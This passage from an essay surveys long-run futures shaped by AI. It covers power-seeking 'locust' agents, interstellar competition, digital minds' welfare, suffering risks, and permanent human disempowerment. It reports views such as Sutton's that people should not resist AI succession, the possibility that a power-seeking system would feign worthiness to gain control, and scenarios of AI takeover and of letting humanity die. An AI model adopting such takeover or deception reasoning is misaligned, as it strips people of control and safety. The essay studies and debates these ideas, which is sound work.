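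Carlsmith worries that competition could gradually push ordinary goals toward those of a "locust", an agent that values power for itself, even though hardly anyone would have a reason to build one deliberately. Such an agent might have a slight advantage over one that seeks power for some other purpose, because it doesn't have to keep checking whether more power still serves that purpose.

On the other hand, a patient agent could expand as fast as a locust until nothing was left to claim, and only then use its resources for what it really wanted. Assadi traces this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012. A probe would already carry an AI system and an enormous technical library, so instructions about what to do after the race would add very little mass and might slow it by one part in a trillion. This strategy works only if the agent is willing to do whatever the locust does during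 the race, which might include things a good agent would refuse to do.

### A slightly faster frontier

Suppose two civilisations start expanding at the same moment from stars 10 light-years apart, and one expands 1% faster. Each can defend whatever it reaches first. By the time the slower one has travelled 1,000 light-years, the faster one has made up the 10 light-years between them and is ahead in every direction. Even though the slower civilisation can defend its territory, it keeps only a region about 1,000 light-years across, a small part of one galaxy. The faster one can take everything else.

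If two civilisations differed in speed by one part in a trillion, the faster one would need 10 trillion light-years to get ahead. The reachable universe extends only about 16 billion light-years, so the two would divide it almost equally. Ignoring the expansion of space, the slower civilisation would avoid being surrounded only if its speed were within about one part in 1.6 billion of the faster one's.

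It is unclear how much a civilisation would have to burn to stay that close. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, for a gain of less than 1% in speed. To be sure that no rival could surround it, a civilisation would need probes within one part in 1.6 billion of the speed of light. Each kilogram would take over 4,000 times as much energy as at 99%, before counting the fuel for braking. Dust would probably limit probes to speeds well below that. If so, the limit might be similar for all civilisations, and burning more galaxies would not raise it. They could still burn resources on more probes or on weapons to escort them.

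A late start could matter as much as a slow probe. If two systems expand from Earth at the same speed and one launches a year later, the later one reaches every galaxy a year after the other. Without a rival, a system that delayed a year to save people would lose about two parts in ten billion of everything within reach. If a rival had enough probes to claim every galaxy, the same delay could lose the system nearly all of it.

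### Whether defence wins in space

If civilisations cannot defend what they hold, arriving first matters little. The faster civilisation could turn back and conquer its neighbour's 1,000 light-years, or a slower one with better weapons could conquer the faster one's galaxies. Selection would then continue long after all the territory had been claimed, and it would favour skill at war. Suppose a round of conquest takes a million years, and the best conquerors grow 1% more than everyone else in each round. If they started with a millionth of all resources, they would hold as much as everyone else combined after about 1.4 billion years, well within the trillions of years that the longest-lived stars will shine.

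Defence is thought to have the advantage mainly because of distance. An attacker has to send an army across light-years, while the defender can prepare during the journey and use the resources of a whole star. One reply to Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this, which is reasonable because there has never been an interstellar war to learn from.

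An attacker's target may also be very exposed. A Dyson swarm is one of the most efficient ways to collect energy, but it could not easily dodge a projectile moving at nearly the speed of light. If its owner had to replace it with something smaller and tougher, even a successful defence would mean collecting less energy. Some physicists think that empty space may be unstable. If so, a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a collapse that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A civilisation could not gain territory this way, but threatening to do it could be very effective.

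Assadi sees the Andaman Islands as a possible historical precedent for safety through distance. Hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. That protection ended when ships improved. The expansion of the universe might give more permanent protection, since in tens of billions of years it will put separate groups of galaxies out of one another's reach.

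The philosopher Émile Torres is more pessimistic, using evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to argue in *Nautilus* that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that Torres's picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

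### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge thinks pessimists misunderstand competition. In his December 2025 keynote, he pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, other species have more to gain by exploiting its weaknesses. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, and it can sustain many ways of life at once. Organisms also have limited energy, so none can be best at everything.

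Millidge also points out that competition produced human values. Animals with friends are more likely to survive a bad year, and groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Even anger and envy are useful, because they motivate people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

The prisoner's dilemma from Salib and Goldstein's argument, in which peace is worth 3, a one-sided attack 4 and mutual war 1, shows how this can work. Suppose that the two sides meet again and again instead of once, that each values the next round at a fraction *δ* of the present one, and that a victim never trusts its attacker again. Staying peaceful is then better if

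*3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)*

which is true whenever *δ* is at least one-third. Even fairly impatient agents would keep the peace, as long as each expected the other to do so.

Millidge lists several conditions for this kind of competition to produce values like ours. Most of them seem more likely to hold among AI systems than between AI systems and people.

| Condition | Among AI systems | Between AI systems and people |
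|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible, if weaker systems can unite against a stronger one | Unlikely to last |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | Likely, unless their goals are directly opposed | Only while people have something to offer |
| Repeated dealings and a memory for cheats | Likely, since software can last and keep records | Likely, but people may be unable to punish a cheat |
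| Good communication | Very likely, perhaps by sharing thoughts directly | Possible, but slow |
| A need to guard against cheating | Uncertain, since they may be able to read one another's code | People would need protection and might not get it |
| Limited ability to calculate | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The last two conditions are less obvious than the others. Millidge thinks much of morality exists to prevent cheating, so a society in which cheating was impossible might lose values that people care about. He also thinks rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for agents that cannot work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. A superintelligence might be able to work this out, so it could cooperate for millions of years without valuing cooperation, and stop as soon as cooperating no longer benefited it.

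Even if AI systems treated one another well, they might not cooperate with people. Players in the repeated game have a reason to cooperate because a victim can withdraw its future cooperation. If people had nothing that an AI system wanted, it could take 4 from them in every round instead of 3, and caring about later rounds would give it no reason to stop.

Humans sometimes care for those who can never repay them, such as strangers' children and injured animals, perhaps because human kindness relies on rough rules that apply more widely than they need to. AI systems might pick up similar rules from human writing, and those rules would probably survive selection unless following them made a system lose to its competitors. Kindness to the weak could also help a system show its rivals that it could be trusted when nobody was able to punish it, though this would be less useful if they could inspect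 its code.

Millidge also imagines AI systems merging into "super-minds", much as single cells joined to form animals. Each system would join only if its own values were represented, so the combined mind might end up with goals that most of its members could accept. People would have little to contribute to such a merger, which is partly why Millidge hopes to connect human brains directly to machines. He also warns that competition could reappear inside a super-mind through "mind cancer", in which one part starts to reproduce at the expense of the whole.

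### What could end selection

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Anyone who thinks selection is inevitable without at least one of them can calculate a minimum probability for it:

*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no strong defence)*

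where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. With probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%, for example, the minimum is 15%. To dismiss the possibility, one has to be very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

A world government could ban practices that would otherwise spread, but it would have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time life on Earth has left. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI could make lock-in last far longer than any human institution has. Assadi, who draws on their work, points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system doesn't have to age, and if its goals did drift, someone could restore an earlier version. The philosopher William MacAskill also argued in 2025 that advanced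 technology could make some of this century's choices last for an extremely long time.

Computers can copy information far more reliably than living things can. Suppose each stored copy of a goal has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error at any given point. If a system keeps three independent copies and goes with the majority, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10¹⁷. These backups protect a goal from accidental errors, but a system could still decide to change its goal, and two perfect copies of a system could learn different things and come to interpret the same goal differently.

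Perfect copying alone would not end selection either. It would stop new goals from appearing by accident, but if locusts and kinder systems both existed at the start, the locusts could still spread at the others' expense. Exact copying would even help the locusts by keeping them from becoming kinder. To stop selection, a civilisation would also need a way to keep rivals with different goals from overrunning it.

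Binding agreements could do this without a single ruler. Rivals could hand over deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows why joint engineering is risky. Contestants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked honest but could be fooled. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could pretend to disarm. AI systems might be better at both finding and hiding such tricks. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may not understand their own workings well enough to prove that they will keep a promise.

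Distance makes any of these arrangements harder. A message to the nearest star takes over four years, and one to another large galaxy takes millions of years. Millidge suggests that a system might refuse to send out a probe if it expected the probe's goals to drift too far. Refusing would protect the system's goals at home but leave more of the universe to systems indifferent to such drift.

### The danger of stopping competition

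Preventing anyone from building a locust could mean inspecting every laboratory and probe, and using force against those who refused. Whoever held that power could also use it against people who merely disagreed. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

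The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, considers a global totalitarian state the worst outcome for human freedom. Its leaders would have no outside world to compare it with, and so no direct evidence that a better way of life existed. The state could also stagnate without threatening its own survival, and stagnation might even make it more stable.

The choice between competition and a central power depends on how likely each kind of failure is. Suppose uncontrolled competition would lose 20% of the future's value, the estimate in the reply to Carlsmith, and a permanent tyranny would lose all of it. Creating a central power is worthwhile only if it has less than a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. If a decent central power would still lose 10% of the future's value through stagnation, the limit falls to about 11%. Someone who thinks competition would do more damage because defence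 will be weak in space should accept a greater risk of tyranny.

Controlling competition could also leave a civilisation poorly prepared to meet alien locusts. Carlsmith accepts that it would probably lose to them, but he guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

Narrower controls might prevent the worst kinds of competition with less danger of tyranny. A treaty could ban locusts and allow every other goal. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote agreements among many powers than a world government. The parties could also build a few shared rules into every probe before launch, so that no central authority would have to enforce them later. But nobody could recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light to correct a mistake in those rules. The rules would have to be right before the first launch, and a race to launch first would leave very little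 time to check them.

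## Whether a future run by AI could be good in itself

If people died out and conscious machines took their place, enjoying their lives for billions of years, many philosophers would say that the future still contained a great deal of good, and some would prefer it to a future of people. Hardly anyone would say the same if the machines felt nothing and made only paperclips.

The value of such a future would depend on whether the AI systems were moral patients, whether their lives went well, and whether they made anything else worth having. The future could be good even if the systems felt nothing, for example if they looked after a planet full of contented animals. It could also be worse than an empty universe if the systems could feel and spent most of their time in pain.

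Even if a future run by AI would be good in itself, it could still be wrong to bring it about. If a burglar gives stolen money to a children's hospital, the theft is wrong even if the hospital does a lot of good with the money.

### Whether AI systems would be moral patients

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists think it consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so on their view a system without experiences has no welfare. Others think it consists of getting what one wants, and some of them would say that a system can have welfare if it pursues goals without feeling anything. On that view, an unconscious AI with the goal of proving theorems would be better off each time it proved one.

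Barnett, who expects AI systems to bargain with people, also expects many of them to be conscious. Octopuses seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. So consciousness probably evolved more than once, and Barnett doubts that it is rare among sophisticated minds. But octopuses and humans both have nervous systems and bodies to protect, so their example doesn't suggest that every intelligent system needs consciousness.

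For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people for probabilities and written reasons in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

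The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median estimates were a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, like today's AI models. If such a system arrived by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people.

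Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. A larger survey they cite is somewhat reassuring, because AI researchers and members of the American public also gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. But this agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so none of these people could have learned from past mistakes.

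Participants disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists pointed out that developers could design minds to be happy and that the minds might be able to improve themselves. Pessimists expected developers to neglect welfare, and worried about mistreatment and about suffering during training.

### How much welfare digital minds could have

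Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than people from the same resources. They start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom consider the name offensive to beings that might one day exist, and call them *super-beneficiaries* instead. They describe nine ways a digital mind, or a population of them, could become a super-beneficiary.

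| Route | What digital minds could have |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Exact copies within moments, for as long as there is hardware to run them |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine |
| Speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | Little boredom or pain, and pleasures that do not fade |
| Range of pleasure | Pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce |
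| Easily satisfied preferences | A wish that comes true at once, such as that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Strong preferences | Desires more intense than any human's |
| Other goods | More knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements |
| Size of mind | Whatever size produces the most welfare for its cost |

Energy needs alone could make a large difference to how much life is possible. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

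Running a mind 1,000 times faster takes roughly 1,000 times as much hardware, so a given amount of computing still produces about the same number of years of experience. But all those years can go to one existing mind instead of a thousand new ones. This matters to people who think morality is about making existing beings happy, not creating more happy beings.

Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that designers could improve on human pleasure. An animal can lose all its future descendants in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal raises its expected number of descendants by nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers could avoid this imbalance by creating a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human agony.

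Some of these routes depend on disputed theories of welfare. If getting what one wants is all that matters, a mind that wants only for fourteen stars to exist has a perfect life. Many people would reject the theory rather than fill a galaxy with such minds. Shulman and Bostrom reply that, with several routes, at least one is likely to work. That is a good reply to doubts about particular theories of welfare, but all nine routes assume that digital minds can be moral patients, and all fail if they cannot.

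It is also unclear how soon this would matter. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. However, this forecast covers only those ten years, and the future could last billions.

### Dividing resources between people and digital minds

If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let people die out once they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that is nearly as good for the digital minds and far better for people.

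| Who gets the resources | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| People get everything | A small fraction of the best | The best |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | The best | The worst |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, people get 0.01% | About 99.99% of the best | Perhaps over 90% of the best |

At the upper estimate of 10²⁰ reachable stars, 0.01% is 10¹⁶ stars. That is more than a million for each of 8 billion people, and it is hard to think of anything they would lack.

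The sacrifice involved in the compromise looks larger in absolute terms. If Bostrom is right that reachable resources could support 10⁵⁸ simulated lives, the human share could have supported 10⁵⁴ such lives. A utilitarian who was certain of the theory would consider that an enormous loss. Shulman and Bostrom's case is stronger for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, or who needs the agreement of people with other views.

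Such a compromise may be harder to keep than to agree on. Suppose a government has $100 trillion a year to spend on a basic income, which gives 10 billion people $10,000 each. If 10 trillion digital minds then qualify on equal terms, everyone gets about $10, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a person. The digital minds would also outnumber human voters by a thousand to one, so they could change the tax system and property law.

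Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could reproduce as quickly as digital minds could. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves, all the copies of one person might have to share a single vote. It would not be unfair to apply the same rules to digital minds.

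Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating digital minds that want to protect people's share. The minds would support the arrangement willingly, but only because someone had designed them to. Most people would be uneasy about parents who edited their children's genes to make them obedient, and Shulman and Bostrom think it is fair to ask whether designing willing minds would be any different.

### Suffering on a vast scale

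The ability to design minds could also make the future much worse than extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Even if only one life in a trillion were hellish, a future with 10⁵⁸ lives would contain 10⁴⁶ hellish lives, compared with the about 10¹¹ people who have ever lived.

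Whether such a future would be worse than nothing depends on how much weight suffering deserves. Suppose each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −*w*. The future is then worse than an empty one if

*share of miserable lives > 1 ÷ (1 + w)*

If suffering and happiness count equally, more than half of all lives would have to be miserable for the future to be bad overall. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives suffering around 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which lowers the threshold to between 20% and 9%. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so for them a single tortured life could be enough.

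Sotala and Gloor describe three ways in which a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale:

- It might build workers that can suffer. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence might use it for the same reason if it was the most efficient method.
- It might run simulations of conscious beings. It could do this to study human psychology or replay the evolution of life, or it could threaten to torture simulated people in order to blackmail someone who cared about them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime".
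- It might have values that are nearly right but contain a terrible flaw. Some doctors in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they could cause improper dreams. An AI system that learned human values from history might learn that sort of priority too.

A superintelligence could build workers that suffer without intending cruelty, either because it is indifferent to them or because it cares only about humans. Sotala and Gloor point out that even one with utilitarian goals might do so to settle space sooner, since by one of Bostrom's estimates each second of delay loses 10¹⁴ potential lives.

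One reason to hope that happiness would still outweigh suffering is that nearly everyone wants good things for their own sake, while very few people want suffering for its own sake. Shulman argued in 2012 that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for happiness could be enough, because minds designed for happiness would produce so much of it. This argument holds only if somebody wants happiness enough to create it deliberately. If a single indifferent system controlled everything, the balance of happiness and suffering would depend on whether its workers happened to enjoy their work.

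Sotala and Gloor give one reason to think a superintelligence's workers might not be happy. According to a theory they cite, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, as when fear makes an animal run away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might have more use for fear than for play. This is very speculative, since a superintelligence might be able to direct its workers without giving them any feelings.

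Human control of AI would not remove the risk of suffering. If an obedient AI gave every living person a galaxy and set no rules for its use, some people would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. Sotala and Gloor also think that a flawed attempt at utopia could contain much more suffering than a future shaped by completely alien goals, because a system with a model of human values has most of what it needs to produce the opposite. They suggest giving AI systems simple fallback goals that rule out the worst outcomes, which may be much easier than getting human values exactly right.

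### Successors that people might welcome

Sutton thinks of AI systems as humanity's children and accepts that they may replace people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also told an audience that people should not resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as an extension of their own civilisation. He warned against keeping AI systems in an inferior position.

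In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that succession is inevitable because nobody can decide on behalf of all humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Someone could accept all four claims and still think the result would be terrible. Sutton compares AI successors to children to make succession seem welcome, but parents are glad to be succeeded by their children partly because they know roughly what children are like. Few people would be proud of a machine that turned galaxies into paperclips, even though people had created it.

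The podcaster Daniel Faggella adds the condition that seems to be missing. He interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future instead of humanity. This would exclude the "locusts" that only want to spread, however successful they were. But people would have to recognise a worthy successor before handing over control, and a system that wanted power would have a reason to appear worthy.

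Soares partly agrees. He has written that he would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand. But he doesn't think AI developers are likely to create one on their current path, because he sees fun, curiosity and friendship as results of humanity's particular history, much as Yudkowsky sees kindness. He therefore disagrees with Sutton mainly about what AI systems are likely to be, and much less about whether successors have to be human.

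### Whether human control would produce more value

Barnett thinks people compare AI-run futures with an idealised human one. He expects that if humans kept control, they would spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Very few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and many have preferences that get in the way, such as wanting to keep nature untouched. AI systems that learned from human writing would share many human concepts and might be conscious, so they could enjoy getting what they wanted. Barnett sees no obvious reason why an AI's desire for a paperclip should matter less than a person's desire for an expensive watch.

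He concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally, it is unclear whether making AI systems share human preferences is good or bad. He still thinks it is clearly good for people alive today, because systems that shared their preferences would want to keep them alive.

Greenblatt replies that Barnett is wrong about where value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems that set out to create good lives, and hardly any from the by-products of economic activity. He thinks that even among agents who wanted to create good experiences, one agent's idea of a good experience could "easily" be worth 100 times less than another's for the same amount of computing.

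This means that a small group could matter a great deal. Greenblatt imagines that 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computing to do good, while 90% want status and compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The 10% could then buy most of the computing cheaply, because the others have little use for it. A rough way to compare the two futures is

*value = share of resources used to do good × value per unit of resources*

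If people use 10% of their resources to do good, and each unit is worth 1, the total is 0.1. If AI systems use 90% but each unit is worth a hundredth as much, the total is 0.009. The human future is then about 11 times better, even though most people in it have no interest in creating value for others. But if the AI systems' idea of a good life were half as good as the human one, their total would be 0.45, and the AI future would be better.

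The answer therefore depends heavily on how similar human and AI values would be. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to reach broadly similar conclusions after long reflection. He expects AI systems to agree with them less, because training would give them somewhat "messed up" values. He summarizes this view without arguing for it in detail, describes his comments as messy, and admits that he may be biased because he works on preventing AI takeover.

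Another of Barnett's critics offers a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, and a human-run future divides its resources equally among a thousand of them, including yours. Your values then get a thousandth of the resources. If AI systems instead pick their values at random from the same million, your values get only a millionth on average. Barnett answers that, by the same reasoning, people should worry about their grandchildren, whose values will also differ from their own. The critic partly accepts this, but points out that people share much more background with their grandchildren than with AI systems.

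That model assumes that "good" means what a particular person would endorse. If there are moral truths and AI systems would discover them, as Dalrymple hopes, their values would not be random. If there are no such truths, an AI system could make the same calculation using its own values and conclude that human control would be a disaster.

Greenblatt doubts that the whole dispute comes, as some people suspect, from loyalty to the human species, because he thinks the people who object to AI control would be much less worried about intelligent aliens. He believes they are pessimistic, perhaps too pessimistic, about how AI systems in particular would behave. They would have some grounds for pessimism if a system had seized power, since its developers would have failed to make it respect people's wishes, but not if people had freely chosen the system as their successor.

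### Why most futures may fall far short of the best

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that human-run futures could also lose nearly all their potential value. The paper is from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They call a future a *eutopia* if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best future people could realistically hope for, and "mostly great" if it achieves at least 50%.

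Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that would delight many people. A hundred billion people live happily on Earth or elsewhere, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could still be far from the best. It might be tiny compared with what could exist in other galaxies. Its people might own digital minds as property, or let digital minds with worthless aims outvote everyone. They might also be wrong about what matters, and fill space with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship matter too, or spend everything on knowledge and friendship when only bliss does.

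Their main model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With *N* independent factors,

*average value = (1 ÷ 2)ᴺ*

With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. One future in a thousand scores at least 0.48, so that score can stand for the value of the best realistic future. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, about 7% of 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures would be mostly great.

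The result depends strongly on multiplying the five factors. If they were averaged instead, the typical future would score 0.5. Multiplication is reasonable for some pairs of factors, since a huge population of beings who feel nothing has no happiness at all. It is less obvious that a future of free and happy people would be worth almost nothing because they were too alike. A society that gets one factor right may also be more likely to get the others right. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one or less. If the factors are independent, 67 are enough to produce a value that low. Such an extreme result is a reason to doubt the model as well as to be pessimistic about the future.

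Calling such a future a failure can also be misleading. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wonderful for everyone in it.

People could reach a great future even if very few possible futures are great. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a great future to an aeroplane. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, but there are many aeroplanes because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a society that deliberately looked for the best future might find it. They note that AI systems could run such a society, if the systems reached the right moral view and acted on it.

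Their argument implies that the human side of Barnett's comparison is worth less, but it does not show that the two sides are equal. In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophes such as extinction and AI takeover, and futures in which it avoids them are worth 10% of the best possible future. Eliminating the 20% risk would add 2% of the best future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged but raising the value of those futures to 100% would add 72%, which is 36 times as much.

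This assumes that a future lost to AI takeover is worth roughly nothing. Suppose instead that it is worth *v*, and that the whole 20% risk comes from AI takeover. The gain from preventing it is then

*0.2 × (10% − v)*

| Value of an AI-run future (*v*) | Gain from preventing takeover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1.98% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0 |

If an AI-run future is worth half as much as a human-run one, preventing takeover gains half as much as it would if the AI-run future were worthless. If it is worth only a hundredth as much, the gain is almost unchanged. In either case, improving the values of whoever ends up in control could matter more than who they are. Greenblatt also thinks it could be very valuable to influence the preferences of AI systems that might take power, though he considers human control even more valuable.

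### Claims that a better future cannot cancel

All these comparisons add up value across the whole future. Many people think this leaves out something essential, namely individual rights. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give her organs to five others, even though more people would live. If people have rights of this kind, an AI system that killed everyone would wrong them, and creating happy minds afterwards would not compensate them, however many it created.

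A related view is that there is no moral reason to create happy beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up morality as "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the prospect of a galaxy of blissful machines does not count in favour of replacing humanity, because nobody would miss out if the machines never existed. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, since those people do not exist yet either. Someone can avoid this by giving existing people extra weight while still counting future ones, but then enough happy machines could outweigh the people alive today.

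The claim about rights is harder to outweigh. It also explains why someone might admire an AI-run future and still refuse to bring it about. Even Moorhouse and MacAskill, who compare futures by their value, say it can be wrong to choose the better outcome if that means taking large risks with other people's lives.

Barnett thinks the worst thing about human extinction would be the deaths of everyone alive, and he compares these to the deaths that ageing would otherwise cause over several decades. The comparison works if only the number of deaths matters. Someone who believes in rights will see a large difference between a disease nobody has cured and a decision to build a machine that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

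Rights of this kind would extend beyond humans. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experiences have the same moral status, whether they are made of cells or silicon. If conscious AI systems already existed, anyone who wanted to regain control by deleting a billion of them would have to explain why that was not mass killing.

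## How people would live with a small share of resources

If people survive in a future where AI systems control almost everything, their welfare will depend on how large and secure their share of resources is, and on whether they have any say in what happens to that share and to the rest. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people never regain control of the rest, however well or badly they live.

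### What one star would give each person

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If ten billion people divided the output of one such star equally, each would have

*3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts*

Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. One star would give each person about 15 trillion times today's average power use, or 1,900 times humanity's current total. If people kept only the Earth, they would have far less, because they would have to leave most of the sunlight for plants, oceans and weather.

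| What people keep | Power for each of ten billion people | Compared with use per head today |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, turning 1% of its sunlight into usable energy | 170,000 watts | About 70 times |
| One star, turning a third of its output into usable energy | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts | About 5 trillion times |
| One star's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts | About 15 trillion times |

Even the smallest of these shares could make everyone rich by present standards, as long as the population stayed at ten billion. If the population doubled every 50 years, the energy available per person from one star would fall to today's level after 44 doublings, or about 2,200 years. Digital people who doubled their numbers every year would reach that level in 44 years. A fixed share can therefore keep people rich indefinitely only if they limit their numbers.

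### Living well under a ceiling

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts this kind of future if companies stay on their present course and soon build AI that can develop technology without human help. It gives about a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that people get a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance of a future seriously at odds with what people would want. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment with a good quality of life. These are guesses, presented without a calculation.

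The optimism about quality of life rests on the idea that knowledge would no longer be scarce. A superintelligence would already know how to cure diseases and build good homes, so doing these things well for people would take little more matter than doing them badly. A mature superintelligence would also have no use for people, so it would have no reason to treat them as farmers treat livestock. It could leave them some problems to solve if they wanted a challenge. All this assumes that the system cares about people in a way they would welcome, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hard part.

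Matter and energy would still be limited. If ten billion people shared a star's energy equally, each would get one ten-billionth of what an AI system could give a single mind by devoting a whole star to it. None of them could grow into a mind of that size unless the others gave up their shares.

The share also limits how long a civilisation can last, because

*years it can last = energy stored ÷ energy used per year*

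The Sun will give off about 6 × 10⁴³ joules in its remaining 5 billion years. Ten billion people living on today's average use about 8 × 10²⁰ joules a year. If they could store all the Sun's energy, it would last them nearly 10²³ years, though nobody knows how to store energy for that long. A civilisation with 100 billion such stars could last 100 billion times as long, or support 100 billion times as many people. This limit is so high that it would barely constrain anyone who wants a life like today's, only healthier and longer, but it would greatly constrain people who want their minds, or the number of happy lives, to keep growing.

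One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a small share for people a fragile outcome, because people would die out if the AI systems valued them slightly less and get real power if the systems valued them slightly more. This objection is strong if the systems have linear utility, since they would then give people either nothing or a great deal. If they instead divide resources in proportion to how much they value each thing, people could receive a wide range of small shares. Out of 10²⁰ stars, one star and 1% of the stars are both small shares, but the second is 10¹⁸ times larger.

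Another commenter worried that an AI system acting quickly might destroy the biosphere before it had any way to save people. The author accepted that a system that devoted few enough resources to people could let everyone alive at the time of the takeover die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

A third reader asked why intelligent beings should want ever more resources, when so many wisdom traditions recommend moderation. Someone replied that greedy systems would outcompete moderate ones. Another reader pointed out that the heads of trillion-dollar companies are usually less ruthless than warlords, and someone answered that laws and courts make this possible. Moderation matters for humans too, because people who are content with enough lose little if their resources are capped.

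### What could make a share last

If people have a constant chance *r* of losing their share each year, the chance that they still have it after *t* years is

*(1 − r)ᵗ*

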